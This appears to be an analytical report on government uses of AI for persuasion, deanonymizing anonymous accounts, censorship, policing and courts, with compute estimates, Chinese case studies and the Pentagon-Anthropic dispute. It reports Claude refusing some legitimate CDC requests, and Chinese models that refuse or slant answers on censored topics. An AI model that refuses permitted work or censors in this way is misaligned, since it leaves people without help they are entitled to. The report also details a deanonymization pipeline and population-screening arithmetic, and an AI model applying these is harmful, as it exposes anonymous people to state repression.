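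Later experiments also suggest that training compute is a poor guide to persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants on the American minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by about 19 percentage points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. Grok 4 had the largest known training run but the smallest effect. Instructing the models to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall, and it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Comparisons between older models are too weak to support firm conclusions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but it had only three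 to five results for each.

AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come from the amount it writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the same model to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

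Running such conversations for a whole country would take few chips. At 294 words per reply and six or seven replies, the model writes about 2,500 tokens per conversation. To hold one conversation a month with each of 50 million people, a government would need about 17 H100s at the speeds in the LMSYS test of a DeepSeek model, or about 200 if the model wrote 12 versions of every reply. The government would have to keep holding these conversations because the effect fades. When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

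Getting people to take part would be much harder than getting the chips. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they could disagree without risk. In a country where police may visit people who express the wrong opinion, people might falsely tell a government chatbot that it had convinced them, and this would be counted as persuasion if it were measured by comparing their ratings before and after the conversation.

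A government may care less about people's opinions than about whether they vote, inform on neighbours or stay away from protests. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. The 2025 study found a small return to training compute when it measured attitudes, so that result may not apply to behaviour.

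### Identifying anonymous people

In tests of identification, researchers measure recall, the share of people a system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. A system can usually raise its precision by guessing only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67% recall), and 90% of the names it gave were correct (90% precision). It cost $1 to $4 per person. In two small tests with Reddit users, recall was 52% at 72% precision in one and 25% at 90% precision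 in the other.

At those prices, a government could investigate a million anonymous accounts for $1 million to $4 million. If the Hacker News rates held, it would correctly identify about 670,000 people and wrongly accuse about 74,000 others. The rates would probably be worse in practice, because the Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages and so had little reason to hide.

A larger experiment broke the work into steps. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each account, and a similarity search found the 100 accounts closest to each profile. A cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, picked the most likely account, and GPT-5.2 checked the choice. The recall depended on the method and on how certain the guesses had to be:

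| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, selection and a check with little reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, selection and a check with more reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

More reasoning made no difference at 90% precision but raised recall by a quarter at 99%. A secret police force could therefore save on inference unless it wanted to be nearly certain. The table does not show how capable the model has to be, because the researchers did not repeat the final check with models of different sizes. They needed the strongest model only once per person, so even a government renting a foreign frontier model could use it sparingly.

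How much a person had written mattered more than how much the model reasoned. In a test that matched Reddit users across film forums, more reasoning raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision. Recall ranged from 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

Police also have data that these researchers did not, such as phone registrations, addresses and payment records. A government that can order a platform to hand over a user's phone number may not need AI to identify that user. The method is more useful against people who write on foreign platforms, and they can weaken it by revealing little about themselves.

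### Sorting posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. The models had to apply Bluesky's rules on content such as pornography, threats and intolerance. The researchers labelled every post by hand, and judged that the rules were broken by 2.7% of a set of 1,000 random posts and 84% of a set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already flagged.

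| Model | Recall, random posts | Precision, random posts | Precision, flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (open-weight, 31 billion parameters) | 67% | 42% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 (open-weight) | 62% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 (closed) | 67% | 55% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 (closed) | 58% | 31% | 87% |

The open-weight models did better than GPT-5.6 on random posts and about as well as either closed model on flagged ones. The random set contained only about 27 violations, so the difference between 58% and 67% recall is only two or three posts. All four models found far more violations than Bluesky's own system, which caught 12%.

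Detailed rules on how to apply each label roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and improved a combined score of precision and recall by up to 25%. Llama Guard, which its developer tuned to detect unsafe material, did much worse than the general model it was based on. A censor might therefore gain more from writing clear rules for a general model than from training a specialized one. With the full rules, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute, or 70,000 a day.

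*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that newer open-weight models with reasoning, which can run on consumer devices, detected harmful Bluesky posts as accurately as closed models did, with no extra training. It notes that in earlier research, open-weight models that could run on such devices either did poorly or needed extra training. Any government now seems able to run a model that is good enough for this task, at least in English.

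Hate speech is harder to detect. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, of which 0.29% were hateful on average. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones, and older, specialised classifiers had the same problem. They often confused hatred with rude language or with quotations of hateful remarks. The human labellers agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how much a stronger model could improve.

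The older classifiers were still good at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Roughly three in every 1,000 tweets were hateful, and a reviewer who read the 32 with the highest scores would find one or two of them. This saves 97% of the reading, but the reviewer still has to read about 22 tweets for each hateful one found. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that Twitter's reported staff, working this way, was large enough to prevent only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech.

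Performance also depends on the language. Tonneau and colleagues found the classifiers especially poor in non-European languages. Arabic tweets would need at least ten times as many reviewers to reach the level of moderation that German tweets reached with about 1,000, partly because there are more Arabic tweets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, cites tests in which results varied widely across fifteen African languages. It adds that users in poorer countries have suffered both from missing moderation and from keyword filters that delete harmless posts.

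Larger models do not reliably close this gap. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often labelled Bangla hate speech better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though none was reliable and all are now old. Extra training may not close it either. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, reports that tuning open-weight models on hate speech from social media made them worse in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. These languages probably lack good examples more than anything else, and a government would need native speakers to label them, because neither training compute nor inference compute can replace those speakers.

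None of these experiments tested whether models can detect criticism of a government. Such criticism may be harder to recognise than pornography, since people who fear punishment disguise it. But a censor can define criticism very broadly, which would make it easier to detect.

### False alarms in a whole population

The Bluesky test also illustrates Anastasopoulos and Lian's point that a system flags mostly innocent people when its targets are rare. The four models' precision was 87% or 88% when most posts were violations, but only 31% to 55% on random posts. The results imply that the models wrongly flagged roughly 1.5% to 3.6% of the harmless random posts.

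The precision of any alarm system depends on three numbers: the share of people who are real targets (p), the share of those targets that the system finds (r), and the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake (f):

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Anastasopoulos and Lian's example uses a rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a country of 50 million people would have 5,000 targets. Suppose these targets are organising a protest, and a model that classifies everyone's messages each day finds 80% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4,000 organisers and about 500,000 other people.

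If each case took an officer a day to examine, the police would need 504,000 officers at work every day. A force as large as the Stasi, relative to population, would have about 280,000 people in total. The police could quickly dismiss some repeat alarms about the same people, but they would still have far too many cases.

| System | People flagged per day | Organisers among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
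| 1% false alarms | 504,000 | 4,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% false alarms | 54,000 | 4,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% false alarms | 9,000 | 4,000 | 44% |
| 1% false alarms, then a second check | 28,600 | 3,600 | 13% |

A better model can therefore save far more in police work than in computing. In the last row, a stronger model reviews everyone the first model flagged. It dismisses 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the organisers. If it read 20,000 tokens about each person and wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the review would occupy about 22 H100s at the speeds in the LMSYS test and save 475,000 officer-days of work every day.

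Almost any government could obtain 22 chips, but it might lack a model that can dismiss 95% of the false alarms. More copies of the first model would not help, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Training compute therefore matters, although the government needs only access to a strong model and can limit its use to 1% of the population. *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (2026) studies the same arrangement for video, with a small model near the camera and a larger one on a server.

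Small experiments cannot establish the very low error rates that such screening requires. Lermen and colleagues also tested matching on Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later profile. They report that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method could identify at least 9% of the users who had one, at 90% precision. By the formula above, this would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, but the test included only 5,000 users without a match. Even if the method made no false guesses about them, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of its guesses would be right.

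The error rate that a government can accept depends on what it does with the alarms. If a censor deletes flagged posts automatically, no officer has to review each case. At a 1% false-alarm rate, users would lose one harmless post in 100, which many governments might accept. A weak model may therefore be adequate for deleting posts, but using it for arrests would produce more alarms than the police could handle unless they were willing to detain people without checking.

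Police may also not know their own error rate. *VESSI* (2026), a system for analysing surveillance video, judges models partly by how often and when they raise alarms, because real footage does not come with correct answers. A police force could get answers by investigating samples of both the people the system flagged and the people it did not. But if officers force confessions from the people they arrest, the force's records will count false alarms as successes, and any model it trains on those records will learn to repeat the errors.

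## AI systems that governments already use for policing, censorship, propaganda and administration

Governments already use AI on whole populations, and the best-documented systems are Chinese. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) pieced together how these systems work from procurement documents, company filings, state media and job advertisements. The study comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that often criticises Beijing and is partly funded by the Australian government. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for it.

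A bigger problem is that much of the evidence consists of claims by Chinese officials and vendors about their own products. Ryan and colleagues warn that both have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the claimed abilities may exist only in marketing. A procurement notice shows that an office wanted a system, but the office may never have got it to work.

### City platforms and police

Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has run a "City Brain" since 2018. Neighbourhood systems feed town platforms, which feed a district centre where officials track 150 indicators, such as emergency calls and waste violations. By 2019 the City Brain was sharing more than 8,000 video channels with the police. A 2023 tender from Zhangjiang, one of the towns, describes the town's platform. Zhangjiang had about 2,300 video feeds, along with door sensors, home security devices and water monitors. Baidu, the search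 company, got the job of adding image-recognition software to spot illegally parked cars, street vendors and gathering crowds, and to pass alarms up to the City Brain. According to the tender, the software would also "intelligently enforce the law". That may mean automatic fines, but Ryan and colleagues found no clear account of how it works in practice.

A district can easily supply the inference compute. Western media reported in 2021 that at least 290,000 cameras fed Pudong's system. If a small vision-language model looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, as in Patel's estimate for the United States, it would need about 725 H100e. Zhangjiang's feeds would need six. Covering the whole country would be much harder. One report puts China's national network at 600 million cameras, which would need 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that China had about 2 million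 H100e in total at the end of 2025.

Chinese police have not needed large models so far, because much smaller networks can recognise faces and number plates. Police forces bought such systems throughout the 2010s, before the current generation of language models. In 2020 the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's platform had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. During the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced people who had covered their faces, then visited them at home.

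Chinese local governments began using language models for policing and administration in early 2025. In February, Hangzhou announced that its City Brain had added DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released weeks earlier, to help process data. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements. Police in Weiyuan, a county in the poor province of Gansu, posted that their DeepSeek system analysed suspects' movements and vehicle features to help decide where to send officers. In March, Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to link prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments.

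If even some of these claims are true, police forces with no AI developers of their own could adopt a strong model almost immediately. But the announcements that Ryan and colleagues cite don't include error rates or numbers of cases, and they judge that city platforms are still in the early stages of using generative AI. Pudong has not announced how it uses language models.

### Xinjiang's risk scores

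The harshest known system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang use against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Fergus Ryan, the ASPI study's lead author, describes it in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*. The platform collects data from cameras, phone scanners and informants and gives individuals a risk score. Police can then detain people for a pattern of behaviour, without evidence of a particular crime.

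Early versions of the platform that Xinjiang's police used misidentified some people and wrongly rated others as high risk. The police had orders to follow it without question, so even a very inaccurate system was adequate for them. They were already using it in the late 2010s, when no language model could have done the work. They depended much more on large numbers of officers and informants, and on places to hold people, than on training or inference compute.

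### Censorship as a commercial service

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies do most of the censoring themselves. The largest also sell their tools to smaller ones. Baidu's product works in four steps:

1. Models from Baidu's Ernie family score each text, image, video or live stream for forbidden material.
2. Depending on the score, the software blocks the item, limits its spread or puts it in a queue.
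3. Human reviewers go through the queue, which contains satire, coded language and other borderline cases.
4. Engineers use the reviewers' decisions to train the models further.

Customers can run the system on Baidu's cloud or on their own servers. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells a similar service. Tencent says its service also tracks users' behaviour, gives them risk scores and increases penalties for repeat offenders. A version for offices can check group chats and internal announcements.

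The Chinese government sets the censorship rules and leaves companies to pay for the inference. Private companies therefore own many of the chips used to censor China's internet, and a count of government data centres would not include those chips.

People still do part of the work of censorship. Ryan and colleagues studied about 100 advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Most offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840), and employers asked for "political acumen" and a strong sense of which news is sensitive. The study also cites a finding by the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports work against censorship, that more than 3,000 staffing companies recruited and supplied censors in 2025.

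A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain these jobs. Renting an H100 at $2.35 an hour costs about $1,700 a month, which is as much as two to four reviewers earn. It could read about 17 million posts of 1,000 tokens in that month at the speed in the LMSYS test of a DeepSeek model. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each post would get through about 60,000. Companies must be paying for judgment that their models lack, or for someone to blame when a forbidden post gets through. Better models could remove much of the need for human judgment, which favours training compute as a measure. Ryan and colleagues expect the dependence on reviewers to shrink, but the advertisements can't be used to estimate how fast because they don't give the share of posts that people review.

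### How Chinese models describe sensitive images

For their own test, Ryan and colleagues collected 160 images on 12 topics that Chinese censors were likely to find sensitive, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement) and Taiwan's sovereignty. They added 40 control images and asked each model to describe every image in a few sentences and explain its likely context.

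The researchers tested four Chinese models and two American ones. They ran two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, on the developer's own international service and again on an American company's servers, which made eight set-ups. They gave the instruction in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each version three times. This produced 200 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 14,400 responses.

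| Model | Host | Share of sensitive images that the model described |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | Alibaba | under 30% |
| Qwen3 VL | American company | 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese, 65% in Traditional Chinese |
| GLM 4.5V | Zhipu | none on party leaders or Uyghur protests, under 30% on five other topics |
| GLM 4.5V | American company | nearly all |
| Ernie, DeepSeek VL2, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | various | nearly all |

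The two hosts ran the same model, so most of Qwen's refusals on Alibaba's service must come from a separate filter. Alibaba's error messages, which referred to inappropriate content in the input or output, support this. The filter was crude, since Qwen described all of a control set made up mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches, on the American host but only 85% of it on Alibaba's service.

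The remaining refusals on the American host probably come from training, since they were nearly always written by the model itself and were far more common in Chinese than in English. Training also affected the answers that models did give. Chinese models describing pictures of Tiananmen tended to leave out words such as "crackdown" and "reform". Ernie's description of a picture of a Falun Gong protest in London mentioned China's persecution of the group when the researchers asked in English, but contained a warning to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults" when they asked in Simplified Chinese.

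A filter uses inference compute on every request and stays with the company that runs it. Trained behaviour adds almost no compute per request and is stored in the model's parameters, so a foreign government that downloads Qwen gets the trained refusals without Alibaba's filter.

The test has several limits. It measured how chatbots describe images, which is a different task from finding forbidden posts. The researchers could not use services inside China, where filtering may be stricter. DeepSeek's model was much smaller than the others, so it may have left out details because it did not recognise the scene. GPT-5 also did not name Hu Jintao, China's former president, an omission the study attributes to privacy rules.

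### Propaganda by ranking and by chatbot

China's government also wants companies to promote approved material. A regulation in force since March 2022 requires their recommendation algorithms to follow "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", a term that usually means praise for party policies and national achievements.

Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, is the best-described example. Its owner, ByteDance, trains and runs the system. Software and human reviewers check each uploaded video against political and safety rules, and can block it or lower its ranking. A model then uses data on likes, shares and viewing time to choose which of the remaining videos each person sees. Tencent changed WeChat's video recommendations in 2023 to favour what regulators called wholesome and positive content.

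Spreading propaganda through Douyin's video rankings needs hardly any additional inference, because Douyin has to rank videos for every user anyway. It also requires much less new material, because a ranking system can show a large audience patriotic videos that ordinary users and state media have already made. When the ranking works well, users may think the approved view is simply the popular one.

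Chatbots can also deliver propaganda. In the image test, Qwen and Ernie used the vocabulary of reunification in their answers about Taiwan far more often than the American models did. Ryan and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek's chatbot has about 100 million monthly users, although the DeepSeek model they tested showed weaker signs of censorship than Qwen. An audience of that size gives a government an opportunity to influence people, but the estimate doesn't measure how many users ask political questions or believe the answers. The study also doesn't report how many people the promoted videos reached, so the effect of the chatbots and videos on opinion could be large or close to zero.

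Governments also use AI to learn what the public thinks before they respond. Eefung, a company in Changsha, sells officials software that monitors news sites and social networks, alerts them to rising anger and helps analysts write reports. The company claims its reporting tool makes analysts more than ten times as efficient. As in East Germany, such reports will help only if leaders act on them.

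### Courts that check prosecutors against a model

Shanghai's prosecutors use the 206 System, which the company iFlyTek developed and the city launched in 2019. It uses case files from police, prosecutors and courts to assess whether the evidence is complete, whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous the suspect is, then gives officials a recommendation. Two academics with inside access studied data from 2018 to 2021 and found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but not how the model worked or how accurate it was.

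Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. Their newer system recommends sentences and monitors for deviations. Prosecutors who want to be more lenient than the model recommends, either by dropping a case or by seeking probation instead of prison, have to explain why, fill in an approval form and send it to a senior official.

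In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court ordered all courts to develop AI systems by 2025 and said AI would only ever assist judges. Shenzhen's system for judges covers 85 steps, from filing a case to drafting the judgment, though it began with civil and commercial cases. The judge confirms the key facts and the decision, and the software writes the text. But human review protects defendants only if the reviewer is free to disagree. Chinese courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024, and the Communist Party supervises police, prosecutors and judges.

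Officials mainly report time savings. Anhui province said in April 2025 that its system cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing thefts, injuries and traffic cases by 50% to 70%. Courts need very few chips to read case files with AI. If China's courts handled 40 million cases a year, each with a file of a million tokens, a model with 32 billion active parameters would need about 100 H100s running all year to read every file, on the assumptions used earlier for tax returns, or somewhat more because very long inputs add computation.

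Other countries have similar tools with less reach. Brazil, which also has a chronic backlog of cases, has reportedly developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs in its courts to find precedents, sort cases and draft documents. The Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak adopted a system in 2020 that recommends sentences, and Malaysia is extending it nationwide. Several American jurisdictions use COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and researchers have found serious racial disparities in its scores. COMPAS produces a statistical score that an ordinary computer can calculate without a frontier model or a data centre.

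China's Health Code, a pandemic system that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, gave each person a green, yellow or red status that decided whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. The officials already knew whom they wanted to stop, so they needed no prediction, only a database that determined where people could go and the power to change entries in it.

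### Small training jobs and the one large one

Most of the training behind these systems used very little compute by frontier standards. If Shanghai's 200,000 legal documents averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would contain a billion tokens in total. In the earlier example, tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens took one H100 about a day and a half.

Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean too poorly to monitor what people write in them. About 26 million people in China belong to the four ethnic minorities that speak these languages, too few to attract much commercial investment, so the state pays to develop the models. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds language models for all four languages. Its stated aims include a platform for the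 "prevention and control" of public opinion, which would collect posts, images and videos, detect the sentiment in them and warn officials.

Both training and inference would take little compute. Tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would take about two weeks on one H100, using a millionth of the compute of the largest known training run. Processing 5,000 tokens a day from each of the 26 million people would take the equivalent of fewer than 40 H100s. Good text in these languages is much scarcer than chips. The laboratory has formed a consortium with six regional universities to share language data, and companies still advertise for reviewers who read Uyghur and Tibetan.

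How much of this works is uncertain. The platform is a research goal, and Ryan and colleagues say that the government has begun testing such tools only in some cases. China Mobile's Tibet branch asked for bids in September 2025 to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei chips, which suggests that such a model already exists.

Training models to follow official doctrine mostly takes labour and filtering. A national standard requires developers to exclude any data source with more than 5% illegal or undesirable material, and to check at least 4,000 items from each training collection by hand. They must also test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that break political rules and fewer than 5% of harmless ones. "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" counts as a violation in the test bank. Answering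 2,000 questions takes almost no compute, but the developer has to prepare the data before training begins, so the rule works best on companies that the government can regulate.

The police and prosecutors who adopted DeepSeek depended on one large training run. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training a model with DeepSeek-R1's 37 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 1/150 of the compute used in the largest known run, but 70,000 times that used in Shanghai's legal tuning. A private company paid for the run for its own reasons, and any police force in the country could then use the model for free. China's capacity to train strong models therefore mattered to its police, but because one run served the whole country, that capacity doesn't help predict which provinces will use AI most heavily.

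A foreign government that downloaded the same file would have to accept the doctrine that came with it or tune the model again.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American agencies have access to more AI chips than those of any other government, but in 2026 the Pentagon found that it could not use one of the best models as it wished. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

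American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The terms forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a risk to the military supply chain or to use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without limits.

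Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon also required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts under two different laws.

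- **8 April 2026.** The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label while it considered the case.
- **27 August.** The California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had misused the law behind one of the two designations.
- **25 September.** The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which kept Anthropic off military contracts, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.
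- **13 October.** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued in late November that the D.C. Circuit would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The court had not yet decided at the time.

On 1 May, nine weeks after the ban on Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The agreements cover the department's classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. Several of the eight companies mainly provide computing. The Miami Herald judged their agreements less important than those with OpenAI and Google, because the companies that make the models determine how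 the Pentagon can use them.

A developer's refusal can therefore stop even a government with plenty of hardware from using a particular model. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Barak hoped that a supplier's safeguards would expose mass surveillance by raising thousands of alerts. That would not work here, because only the government could have read the alerts.

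The protection also depended on having few suppliers. A refusal by a single developer with a clear lead could have been effective for longer. Because several good models were on sale, nine weeks was enough to arrange alternatives, far less than the delay of about a year that Patel expected refusals to cause. A government that is content with an open-weight model can use one without anyone's permission.

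The Pentagon also worried about hidden loyalties, even in a model from its own country. The government's legal case rested partly on the concern that whoever trains a model might influence what it does in a crisis. In the California case, it dropped the argument that Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models and relied on a lack of trust in the company. The appeals judges were more receptive, and at the hearing in May Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

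None of this proves that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance. Its technology chief said that no restriction was necessary because law and policy already forbid it. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* replies that the government doesn't count the data it buys as surveillance. Branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. At 50 tokens per record, the small model used in the earlier estimates could read each day's new records with about 1,400 H100e. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Surveillance now depends much less on how many people are willing to do the work, so the way a contract or law defines it matters more.

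Refusals can also come from a model's training. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's requests. The agency had a legitimate need to study dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with it and other companies to fix the problem. An agency with a worse purpose might have had to find another model or retrain an open one.

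### Limits inside the institutions

Even a government with chips, a model and permission may not be able to use all of the model's output. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a choice between checking every alarm and acting without checks, and this choice is visible in China. The censorship industry, which includes thousands of staffing companies, relies on people to check borderline cases. Police in Xinjiang acted on alarms without checking them.

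Scattered data is an earlier obstacle. Ryan and colleagues write that combining records across departments and localities is at least as complex as collecting them. The City Brain's three layers are meant to solve this, and Hangzhou hoped that DeepSeek would help too. More inference can put inconsistent records into a common format, but it can't supply a record that another department refuses to share, nor can it correct a false one. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to hide incidents when Beijing asks for stability and to exaggerate threats when it asks for vigilance.

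China's own rules may further slow companies' efforts to censor new terms, such as nicknames for Xi Jinping, which people can invent in an afternoon. Large platforms have to register their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator and update the entry when they change them, and a major change can trigger a security review.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think such errors lead to swings between harsh and loose control. Their main example is the end of China's Covid restrictions. After almost three years of lockdowns and health codes, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of the rules. It's hard to say how much AI contributed to this. People were angry about being locked in their homes, and would probably have been as angry if officials had used paper passes. The police also identified and punished some of the protesters afterwards,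 the kind of task that Anastasopoulos and Lian agree AI does well.

Iran is an example of how little surveillance can do against a crowd. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions demonstrated in all 31 provinces. The government put the protests down with live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died.

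## Statistical studies linking AI capacity to repression

Researchers have compared hundreds of Chinese localities and dozens of countries to test whether surveillance AI usually works, which individual cases can't show because places like Iran and Xinjiang differ in much more than their software. They find that surveillance technology is associated with more repression in authoritarian states and, in China, with less unrest. But they measure the technology by counting contracts, projects and trade deals, so their results are only indirect evidence about training and inference compute.

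### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed evidence in *AI-tocracy*. They searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They also used a database of world news to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared prefectures, which are cities with their surrounding counties, quarter by quarter.

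When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by more than 0.4. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so police were probably reacting to it.

A booming city might have both more protests and more police contracts, so the researchers also used weather to predict where unrest would occur. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When the researchers counted only the unrest predicted this way, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

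It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy most where there has been trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The researchers instead asked whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. Leaving out the controls, their main estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI stock − 0.01 × AI stock

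In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and cameras cut the weather's effect on unrest by more than half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference.

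The figure of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost nothing to about a half. The stock of AI also isn't random, as the weather is, so prefectures that buy more police AI may differ in other ways. One possibility is that well-run local governments have both more AI and fewer protests, but AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no significant effect on unrest, which is some evidence against this explanation. Censorship could also distort the news data, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

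Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits got desk jobs. This fits Barak's argument that AI can replace some of the staff a government needs for control.
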